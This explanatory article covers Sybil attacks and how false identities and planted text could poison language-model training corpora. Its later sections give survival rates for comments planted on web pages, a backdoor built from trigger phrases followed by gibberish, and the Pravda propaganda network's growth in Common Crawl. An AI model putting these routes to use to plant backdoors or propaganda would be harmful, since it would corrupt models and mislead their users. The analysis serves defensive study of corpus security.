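# Sybil attacks and the manipulation of language-model training data

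## What is a Sybil attack, and how is a training corpus built?

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many false identities in a system that treats each as a separate participant, and so gains more influence than one participant should have. Computer scientists named it while studying peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary machines share work without a central server. The same method works against product reviews, online polls and most other systems that count accounts. It may also work against large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that developers gather from the open web, where one person can publish under any number of names.

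### Entities and identities

A peer-to-peer network has no owner who can vouch for its machines. Its designers assume that some machines will fail or cheat, so they build in redundancy. A storage network keeps copies of a file on several machines, so the file survives if one loses it. A computing network gives the same task to several machines and compares their answers. Some networks also split private data into fragments and send each one to a different machine, so that no single machine can read the whole.

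All of this assumes that different machines belong to different parties. Suppose a network has 1,000 members, one of them hostile, and keeps four copies of every file with four members picked at random. The hostile member can destroy at most one copy of any file. If he registers 9,000 more members, all run by software on his own computer, about nine in ten apparent members are his, and the chance that he holds all four copies of a given file is roughly 0.9⁴, or 66%. The network's records still show four copies in four places. Comparing answers fails in the same way, because several machines controlled by one party can return the same wrong answer, and the network accepts it because they agree.

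The standard account of Sybil attacks comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, which distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is a real actor. Douceur had the participants in a computer network in mind, but the idea also fits a person, a company or a state agency. An identity is what others see of an entity, such as a network address, an account name or a cryptographic key. A participant with no physical knowledge of the others sees only their identities and has to guess how many entities are behind them. Douceur defined a Sybil attack as the forging of multiple identities, and people now also call each fake identity a Sybil. Forging identities can take almost no effort, because the simplest identity in his model is a fingerprint of a public key, a long number that any computer can generate by the million. He also proved that a network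 without a central authority cannot rule out such attacks, except under assumptions that no large network meets.

Brian Zill, a colleague of Douceur's at Microsoft Research, suggested the name "Sybil attack". It refers to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Contributors to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, already called much the same thing "pseudospoofing", but that term did not catch on.

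Fake reviews on shopping sites are a plainer example. In October 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the cosmetics company Sunday Riley Skincare with reviewing its own products on the retailer Sephora's website from late 2015 to August 2017, through accounts that hid who was writing. The FTC quoted a July 2016 e-mail in which Sunday Riley herself asked her staff to open three accounts each, under different identities. Each employee was to invent a persona with a name, a city and a skin type, open a new e-mail address, connect through a VPN (a service that masks a computer's location) set to the persona's city, and always give five stars. She also told employees to "dislike" negative reviews because, she wrote, Sephora's site removed a review after enough dislikes. The company settled the charges under an order that forbids it to pass off such reviewers as independent customers.

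Here the entity is the company and the identities are the Sephora accounts. A shopper looking at the star ratings would have taken each account for a customer. Besides outnumbering honest participants, the accounts could silence them with dislikes.

### From web page to training corpus

A training corpus is the collection of text on which developers train a language model. Most of a typical corpus comes from the web, and developers of open corpora mostly take their web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that downloads pages in bulk and publishes them as regular snapshots. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe Common Crawl as the standard basis for open corpora and trace the web portions of several well-known models' training data to it, including those of GPT and Llama. They add that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. The crawler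 therefore makes the first selection of pages, and developers who download the snapshots have no part in it.

Curation is the work that turns these raw pages into a corpus. Developers differ over the settings, but according to *FLUX* (2026) the core design of their pipelines is largely homogeneous, so one example goes a long way. Dolma 3 is a good one. It is the corpus behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the size of the web portion after each stage:

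| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 104 snapshots up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Web pages in the final mix | 3.15 billion |

First, a program extracts the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other surrounding elements. A blocklist of web addresses then removes known spam and pornography, and simple rules drop documents that are too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive. The rules on length alone removed about 103 billion documents. The blocklist, the only one of these filters based on a page's source, removed 2.3 billion, less than 1% of the total. Another program guesses the language of each document and keeps only the English ones.

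Deduplication comes next. To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. This removed two thirds of the documents that had passed the filters. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of snapshots, the same step cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Much of the copying is innocent, since Common Crawl fetches many of the same pages again in later snapshots.

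Near-copies take more effort. The usual example is one article that appears on several sites under different headers and footers. The program breaks each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and measures how many of them two texts share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in the two texts, so $J$ is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no sequences. Ettinger and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80 and kept only the most recently crawled member of each group of near-copies. They ran this comparison separately on 32 portions of the data, so near-copies in different portions could both stay. Two pages that make the same claim in different words share few sequences, so the program keeps both.

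The Olmo team acknowledges that deduplication has a drawback. Earlier research had found that pages with many copies tend to be better, so the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. The team discarded this signal along with the copies, then reintroduced repetition using its own measure of quality. A classifier, a small program that sorts texts, scored each document by whether it looked more like a set of good examples or more like ordinary web text. The good examples were mainly conversations with chatbots, together with answers from ELI5, a forum where people explain things in simple language. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful answer, but the score doesn't reflect whether the page is true or who wrote it.

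The team also sorted the documents into 24 topics. To decide how much of each topic to include, it trained many very small models on different mixtures and compared their test results. The shares of science and software increased the most. Within each topic, the team removed the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and allowed the highest-scoring ones to appear up to seven times.

About one in eighty of the starting documents reached the final mix. Together with academic papers, computer code and a few smaller sources, they total 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages supply 76% of the tokens and Wikipedia 0.04%. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a larger corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) was trained on 20.7 trillion, including web pages up to October 2025 that went through similar stages.

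### What a model learns from a document

During this first and longest phase of training, which developers call pretraining, a model does one thing: it predicts the next token. It takes a document as a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes how badly the model did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

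The loss $L$ is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. The program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, by a small step in the direction that reduces $L$. In practice, it averages the loss over a batch of many documents before each step. A page containing the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", and a page with "Canberra" in the same place has the opposite effect.

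So training on a document slightly adjusts the model towards predicting that document's text. The formula doesn't include the author, the website or whether the page's claims are true. If the same document appears seven times in training, it adjusts the model seven times.

Hardly anyone reads the documents in a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes training datasets as "beyond what humans can scrutinize". Dolma 3's final mix has 3.87 billion documents, and reading one a minute, day and night, would take more than 7,000 years. The rule-based filters processed the original 252.6 billion documents in about 1,030 hours of machine time, at a cost of roughly $11,300. At this scale, developers judge a filter mostly by how well small test models perform after training on its output, and a few thousand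 unusual pages may not show up in such a test at all.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means placing text in training data to change a model's output or behavior. Graf and colleagues distinguish two aims. An attacker may want to reach the model's users by getting it to repeat a claim or recommend a product. Or the attacker may want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer questions on some subject with nonsense. The attacker they consider has no access to the developer's data or machines. He uses software to post comments on other people's web pages and relies on Common Crawl to collect them. A small fraction of such comments gets through curation.

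A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, usually when the input contains a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built one by adding training documents that each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that has learned the pattern writes gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know which phrase to try.

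*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists backdoor poisoning separately from data poisoning in general. It classes backdoors as attacks on a model's integrity, while data poisoning also appears under attacks on availability, which make a system useless. These categories overlap, since the backdoor of Souly and colleagues makes a model useless on command.

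Neither definition depends on how many names the attacker uses. A single person could poison a corpus under his own name on his own website. False identities matter once a model's answer depends on how many pages agree. Suppose that forty pages in a corpus praise the same face cream, each in different words and at a different address. The filters keep them because they are clean English prose, deduplication keeps them because their wording differs, and training pushes the model in the same direction forty times. Forty satisfied customers may have written those pages, or the manufacturer's staff, or one person with a chatbot. The corpus holds forty documents in every case, however many people wrote them.

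## Why can a network not rule out fake identities by itself?

Douceur deliberately based his proof on a network that is easier to defend than any real one, because a defence that fails there will also fail on the internet.

### Douceur's model

In the model, many participants share one broadcast channel. Every message reaches all of them within a fixed time, and nobody can block it. Participants can also use public-key cryptography to talk privately in pairs and to recognise each other's keys later.

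Correct entities follow the rules, and each presents a single identity. The others are faulty, whether through malice or breakdown, and can do anything their computing resources allow, including presenting several identities. Douceur considers one correct entity, here called the checker, which receives messages from identities it does not know and decides which of them to accept. Ideally, it accepts the identity of every correct entity and no fakes.

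The checker has no trusted agency to ask. It also has no cables running to particular machines, because a cable is already a kind of identification. Whoever laid it knew there was a separate machine at the far end. The checker can therefore only test an identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted.

### Testing identities directly

One machine can send any message that two machines could send. So the only evidence that two identities belong to two entities is that together they do something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur considers three resources that such a test could exhaust. The checker can demand replies within a short interval, which strains a sender's connection. It can give each identity a large amount of unique data to store and ask for excerpts. Or it can send each identity a random number $y$ and ask for two values, $x$ and $z$, that solve a puzzle:

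$$\mathrm{LSB}_n(\mathrm{hash}(x \mid y \mid z)) = 0$$

The hash function scrambles the three joined values into a string of bits, and the last $n$ bits must all be zero. Nobody can predict the output without computing it, so the only way to solve the puzzle is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes only one computation.

A resource test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. A faulty entity with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can do the work of $\rho$ minimal machines, so it can pass $\rho$ tests at once and present $\rho$ identities. This is Douceur's first lemma. According to *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), the fastest hardware solves hash puzzles between a thousand and ten million times as fast as an ordinary device. If a laptop can solve the puzzle in time, the owner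 of one of the fastest machines could therefore pass as at least a thousand people.

Testing all identities at the same time matters even more. If the checker tests them one after another, a faulty entity can pass under one name, then reuse its machine to pass under the next. At one test a day, the weakest machine in the network would collect 365 identities in a year, with no limit on the total. Douceur saw no way to prevent this when the test measures computing speed or bandwidth. A test of storage can catch it, because the checker can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data, and an entity that has reused the disk space will eventually fail. But then every honest participant has to keep most of its disk full of test data. Douceur suggested making the data useful, for instance by having participants store the checker's own files, encrypted with a different key for each participant.

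Maleki and colleagues test identities simultaneously by giving them all the same deadline. In each period, every identity has to finish a computation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors do not speed it up. The input depends on the identity's key and on a random number published only when the period starts, so nobody can work ahead. Faster processors speed up the computation by a factor of only 2 to 8, or about 28 for a hypothetical purpose-built chip, and an attacker who wants 1,000 active identities needs over a hundred processors running at once. At current cloud prices, however, the computation costs less than a cent per identity per month. The scheme also needs a public log that never backdates an entry. Its designers propose spreading the log over several witnesses, which is safe unless too many of them collude. Somebody therefore has to know that the witnesses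 are separate entities, which is the problem the scheme set out to solve.

### Letting identities vouch for each other

Testing everyone is a lot of work for one checker, so Douceur also considers vouching, in which the checker accepts a newcomer once $q$ previously accepted identities vouch for it. Users of PGP, an encryption program, do something similar when they sign each other's keys.

Fake identities can vouch too. Suppose that $q$ is 10. Ten faulty entities can then vouch for as many fakes as they like, and a smaller group can do the same if it is strong enough to pass ten direct tests. Write $F$ for the set of faulty entities, $r_F$ for their combined resources, $r_k$ for those of each one, and $r_M$ for the minimum that one test requires. Each faulty entity can present $r_k/r_M$ identities, rounded down, and the rounding loses less than one identity per entity:

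$$\sum_{k \in F} \left\lfloor \frac{r_k}{r_M} \right\rfloor > \frac{r_F}{r_M} - |F|$$

So the group is sure to reach $q$ identities if its combined resources equal those of $q + |F|$ minimal machines. If $q = 10$, three machines with a combined 13 times the minimum resources are enough, as is one machine with 11 times the minimum. After that, the attackers face no more tests. The checker can raise $q$, but must keep it above the number of faulty entities, which is likely to grow with the network.

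Even a weak attacker can get past the vouching rule if the correct entities test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 correct entities, $q$ is again 10, and the attacker has one minimal machine. He divides the entities into 100 groups of ten. Each day he presents a new name to a different group and passes its tests. After 100 days he has 100 names, each vouched for by ten correct entities, and the checker accepts them all. In general he obtains $g = \lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities, where $|C|$ is the number of correct entities.

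Many distributed algorithms can survive the corruption of only up to about a third of their participants, as Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov note in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*. Douceur concludes that if each faulty entity can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of faulty entities. With $\varphi = 1/3$ and $g = 100$, this is one third of one per cent. The formula is approximate, because the fakes also add to the total number of identities. If they are included, five faulty entities among 1,005 hold 500 of 1,500 identities and reach the limit, so the exact figure is about half of one per cent.

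Both figures understate the attacker's advantage, because its 100 accepted identities can also start vouching, and any ten of them are enough to admit an unlimited number of further fakes. The $\varphi/g$ limit holds only where newcomers cannot vouch.

The remedy is for all correct entities to test newcomers at the same moment, so an honest newcomer has to solve many puzzles at once. Douceur showed that the newcomer can join all the checkers' random numbers into one string and solve a single puzzle on it that counts for every checker. A cheat could use the same method to answer for several fake names, but a checker that tested those names would notice that their answers form identical strings when the parts are joined. Storage tests probably allow no such shortcut, since a disk full of one checker's data has no room for another's.

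Vouching and testing therefore limit fake identities only if all entities have nearly equal resources, all of them test all newcomers simultaneously, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty entities. The lemmas show what goes wrong without each condition. Douceur judges that no large network can meet these conditions, but he does not prove it. His judgement is hard to dispute for web text, because the people who wrote the pages in a training corpus published them years apart, so no test could have reached all of those people at once.

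### Authorities that nobody appointed

Some systems appear to work without an authority but implicitly depend on one. Douceur's main example is CFS, a cooperative file store that derives a machine's identity partly from its network address. An attacker cannot invent addresses at will, because organisations under ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, hand them out. SFS, a network file system, depends on domain names in the same way. EMBASSY, a hardware platform, depends on keys built into its devices, and therefore on the company behind it.

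Douceur warned that an unrelated change to the underlying mechanism can remove the protection without anyone noticing. His example was a privacy feature then proposed for IPv6, the newer internet address system, that would let a machine make up part of its own address. The feature would protect users from tracking but also remove much of the central allocation that CFS relied on.

A network can also loosen such a limit itself. Tor, which hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays run by volunteers, limits how many relays can share one network address. In 2023 it raised that limit from two to eight. In *Identity Amortization* (2026), Maleki, Sainz and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants to run a quarter of the relays that act as directories for Tor's hidden sites. In their model, the higher limit cut the attacker's costs by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an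 address costs relative to a relay.

The reason is that one address or phone number can support several identities. If it costs $K$ and supports $m$ identities, and each identity costs a further $c$, then a defender who assumes one per identity overestimates the cost of a large attack by this factor:

$$\frac{K + c}{K/m + c}$$

Suppose a phone number costs \$1 and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents to set up. The defender expects each account to cost an attacker \$1.10, but it actually costs 30 cents. At published prices for phone verification, the defender would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

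A developer who assembles a training corpus has the central position that a peer-to-peer network lacks, but may still be unable to tell one author from another.

### Later defences

Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, sorted 90 papers by how they addressed the attack. About half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution. Certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but Douceur never explained how the authority would stop anyone from applying twice. In practice someone has to check applicants by hand, and find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. Tying each identity to a trusted device still lets one person get two identities by buying two devices.

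Most of the remaining proposals test resources, and aim only to make attacks expensive. Levine and colleagues doubt that this is enough where a few identities can do the damage, as in Tor, where two relays in the right places can reveal who is talking to whom. They prefer recurring fees to one-time fees, because the cost of a recurring fee grows with the number of identities, while a one-time fee adds only a constant cost. In *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, Mohaisen and Kim (2013) identified a third major family of defenses, beside certification and resource tests, which uses the links in social networks. But Cheng and Friedman had proved in 2005 that attackers can defeat any reputation system that scores identities purely by the pattern of links among them.

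Sometimes the number of identities doesn't matter, because the result is easy to check. A thousand fake accounts cannot convince anyone that they have factored a large number unless they produce the factors. Few claims on web pages are as easy to check. Checking can also be nearly as much work as the task itself, as in SETI@home, where volunteers lend their computers to analyse radio signals. For such cases the survey cites a finding that a large reward for correct results, with occasional audits, works better than giving one task to several volunteers and paying those who give the majority answer.

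Honest participants must keep spending resources on recurring tests even when nobody is attacking, as *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) points out. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the argument that led many researchers to dismiss proof of work, the use of computing puzzles as a defence. The argument assumes that honest participants must spend at least a constant fraction of what the attacker spends, say half. To deter an attack on something worth \$1,000, they must force the attacker to spend \$1,000, so they spend \$500 themselves. They must do this every time, because the attacker can choose when to attack and needs to succeed only once. By the third round they have spent more than the thing was worth. The weak point is the assumption of a constant fraction. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* cites earlier work in which honest participants sometimes spend less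 in total than the attacker, and addresses the harder case of networks whose membership changes quickly.

In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod challenged Douceur's assumption that entities have no location. Real machines do have locations, and messages take time to travel, so a machine can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are a distance $d$ apart, and the only attacker is less than $d/2$ from A. However many identities the attacker invents, none of them can appear to be within $d/2$ of B. A user who stores $n$ copies of a file with identities near A, and another $n$ with identities near B, can be sure that the attacker does not control at least $n$ of the copies, even without knowing which ones.

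Bazzi and Konjevod extend this to attackers who cooperate. With three honest measuring stations that can limit the range of their broadcasts, $k$ attackers inside the triangle can pretend to be in at most $k^2$ places. If there are five attackers and identities appear in 100 places, at least 75 of those places are genuine. The result holds even if the attackers have unlimited computing power. They conclude that Douceur's lemma about uncoordinated vouching no longer holds once distance is taken into account, because accepted identities can then safely admit new ones.

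Bazzi and Konjevod's method still needs an initial set of stations, enough of which are honest, and message delays that reflect distance. A corrupt machine that relays other people's messages can distort those delays, and they have no fully satisfactory answer to that. An attacker can also rent machines in many cities. A reader would learn very little by applying the method to web pages, because the machine that responds usually belongs to a hosting company and its location need not match the author's.

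### Voting when identities are free

Another approach is to admit fake identities but count votes so that no one gains by creating them. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Vincent Conitzer (2007) worked out how far this can go. A voting rule here takes any number of rankings of the alternatives and gives each alternative a probability of winning. It is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike. It satisfies participation if no voter ever does better by staying away, and it is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes, whether or not these match the first. A rule that satisfies participation and is false-name-proof is called anonymity-proof.

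Conitzer proved that a neutral voting rule is anonymity-proof exactly when it works as follows. With some fixed probability $k_f$ between 0 and 1, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws a pair of alternatives at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same member of the pair higher, that alternative wins. If not, the rule picks one of the two with equal probability.

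A short argument shows why the number of votes drops out. Take two alternatives, A and B, and let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that A wins with $x$ votes for A and $y$ for B. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give conditions that reduce, when extra votes cost nothing, to these for votes on A's side:

$$P(x+1, y) \ge P(x, y), \qquad P(x+2, y) \le P(x+1, y)$$

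Suppose a rule for voting between A and B must meet two conditions. The first, called participation, is that a supporter of A must not hurt A by voting. The second is that a supporter who has already voted for A must not gain by voting again under a false name. Together they mean that votes for A after the first change nothing, and the same holds for B. So 100 votes against 1 must give the same result as 1 against 1. If the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats A and B alike, that result is a coin flip. The rule can depend on whether an alternative has any votes, but not on how many.

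The rules do even worse with more alternatives. Suppose every voter ranks the same alternative first out of ten. Even with $k_f = 0$, it wins only if the random pair includes it, which has a probability of 20%.

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) compares voting with free identities to elections in which voters may lie but have only one vote each. In those elections, majority rule between two alternatives works well, because nobody gains by voting for the side they like less. It becomes unsafe only when identities are free. The theorem sets a strict standard, since no voter may ever gain from a false name, whatever the others do. Majority rule fails that standard but may still give the right answer when few people cheat. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) studies this more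 practical situation, treating the number of identities each voter holds as random, and proposes a statistical test for judging the result.

The picture changes if extra votes cost something. Let $c$ be the cost of one additional vote, as a share of what a voter gains if his side wins. Wagman and Conitzer found the best false-name-proof rule for two alternatives. When both have votes and A has at least as many as B, A wins with probability

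$$P(x, y) = \min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x - y)\}$$

With $c = 0.15$, a 5 to 3 vote gives A an 80% chance of winning, and a lead of four votes makes A's win certain. As the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice tends to 1, since large elections are rarely that close. But $c$ depends on what is at stake. For someone who would gain \$1,000 from the result and pays \$1 for each extra vote, $c$ is 0.001, and a win is certain only with a lead of at least 500 votes.

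Voters who share the cost of extra votes can also defeat the rule. The Sunday Riley employees who posted fake reviews were a coalition of this kind. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that withstands such coalitions, but it performs poorly. When $c = 0.1$ and each voter's chance of preferring A is anywhere between one third and two thirds, their rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large elections.

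## What counts as an identity on the web, and how does a fake one enter a corpus?

Nobody votes on what a language model should learn, but a training corpus has rough counterparts to the main parts of Douceur's network. The developer's curation software takes the place of the checker, since it receives pages from strangers and keeps some of them. The other terms line up like this:

| In Douceur's network | In a training corpus |
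|---|---|
| Entity | Whoever writes a text or pays for it |
| Identity | A domain name, an account or a single page |
| Acceptance of an identity | Survival of a text through curation |
| Vote | The effect of that text on the model during training |

None of these matches is exact.

### Domains, accounts and pages

In a peer-to-peer network, an identity is usually a single thing, such as a cryptographic key, but a web page has several identities. Its address contains a domain name, which costs a yearly fee, and sometimes a subdomain, which the domain's owner can add for free. The page may also name an author, and usually nobody checks whether that author exists.

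The number of identities an entity has therefore depends on the unit counted. One example is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates influence campaigns, counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites as of 28 October 2026 (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). In February 2025 it had counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, linked the whole network to one IT company, TigerWeb, in occupied Crimea. A blocklist works on sites, so around a hundred entries would cover the network, but training works on documents, of which the network has 15 million.

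Text can also enter a corpus under somebody else's name. A comment on a blog has no address of its own, so curation treats it as part of the blogger's page. Likewise, if a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from a Pravda site, the claim enters the corpus under Wikipedia's address. In March 2025, CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worked on the same investigation. Its *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes exponential growth in posts with links to Pravda sites since February 2022.

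### What curation accepts

Douceur's checker decides once whether to accept an identity, which then becomes a member. Curation judges each document separately and, apart from the blocklist, ignores its source. This is harder for an attacker in one respect, because a page in a corpus cannot admit other pages the way accepted fakes in Douceur's network can vouch for further fakes without limit. But a rejected page also does no harm to the attacker's other pages. If the filters remove 99 of his 100 pages, the remaining one counts as much as anyone else's.

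Deduplication comes closest to a defence against Sybils, but it compares only text, so it keeps one copy when two authors publish the same text and keeps both when one author publishes two different texts. The Pravda network publishes nothing original. Its English copy of a report by TASS, the Russian state news agency, may well nearly match the one on TASS's own site, and a pipeline like Dolma 3's would keep whichever version the crawler fetched last, which could be Pravda's. The same report in French shares hardly any word sequences with the English one, so a multilingual corpus would keep both.

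Some pipelines do not even remove all identical copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. Deduplication across both corpora would have left 58 million, but FineWeb's developers removed copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot. The average article from these outlets therefore appears about twice, and a page that Common Crawl visits repeatedly carries more weight than one it visits once.

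Quality filters score the writing, so well-written propaganda does not count as low quality. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page carrying a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times what it needed to pass the filter. The blogger vgel pointed out early, in *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, that AI companies seemed to treat filtering as a way to remove "low quality" data, not hostile data.

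### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a planted comment is to reach a training corpus. They split the route into three steps, each conditional on the one before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

First, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl for the traces that comment software leaves in a page's code. To avoid harming real websites, they then worked on stored copies, replacing the existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They ran the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3 on the result.

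| Step | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment platform | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together let 5.5% through. The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but the figures for the separate steps multiply to 0.13%. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because each planted comment was on a different page.

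The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have nowhere to comment. For a page with a comment platform, the chance is about 4%. Graf and colleagues compare their figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data. To do so, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, which is nearly 70 million pages in a snapshot of two billion. The two percentages also measure different things, a share of crawled pages and a share of a finished corpus. A more relevant estimate from Graf and colleagues is for an attacker who wants only 250 documents in the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. That attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, most of which would have no comment box.

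The true figure could be lower, partly because Graf and colleagues looked at the code of stored pages, which does not show whether a site blocks automated posting. Many sites also require an account to comment. In a separate scan of 372,883 pages with comment platforms, only 23% took comments from people without one. If the same share holds for the pages in the main estimate, an attacker who never opens an account could reach about 0.03% of crawled pages. To reach the rest, the attacker needs accounts, which are Sybils in the ordinary sense and subject to whatever checks each site applies. Only the sites check these accounts. In the corpus, the comment appears as a few words in the middle of a page, perhaps with a user name in front.

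The estimate also rests on a single pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. In this pipeline, a comment's content made little difference. Ordinary comments passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on what had failed, did not significantly improve their survival. The filters score whole documents, so a comment's survival probably depends mostly on the page around it.

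Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text. Claims that one company is better than a rival survived rephrasing in 65.3% of documents. Two kinds of backdoor survived far less often. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger phrase for harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Rephrasing also replaces the author's wording, which might have helped an investigator recognise one writer behind several pages. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted comparisons between companies, the models' preferences shifted towards the favoured company.

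Advertisements also put a stranger's text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in the pages they studied. They looked at programmatic advertisements, which software buys and places automatically, and found more than a million slots for them in 330,567 stored pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's software does not run them. None of the slots held a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run scripts, three quarters of the slots filled with frames that browsers keep separate from the page, so no advertising text reached the extracted page. About 6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes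 like any other article.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network publishes on its own sites, so it does not have to get past other sites' comment forms. According to DFRLab's audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says the likely reasons are that the site makes its pages easy for crawlers to find and that Common Crawl's software probably came to rate the domain as more valuable. Nearly all of this growth came after VIGINUM publicly exposed the network in February 2024.

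According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on Common Crawl. But 40,000 Pravda pages is a tiny number beside the roughly two billion pages in each snapshot. If they survived curation at Dolma 3's average rate of one in eighty, about 500 would enter a corpus built the same way. Dolma 3's last snapshot is from December 2024, when the growth had barely begun.

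DFRLab also checked whether a model had already learned texts of this kind. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that completes text and has had no training as a chatbot. The researchers typed in the opening of a known article and looked at whether the model continued it word for word. They ran this test on material from several operations besides Pravda:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
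|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, since most of its articles are newer than the model's data |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, through its site RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that run news sites | Pages without article text in spot checks | No |
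| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Archived with its text | Almost word for word |

Like the advertisements, the Glassbridge pages failed because their text loads only when a browser runs a script. Press releases distributed through the same network do not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce phone numbers from some of them. These paid announcements resemble the sponsored articles that Graf and colleagues left out.

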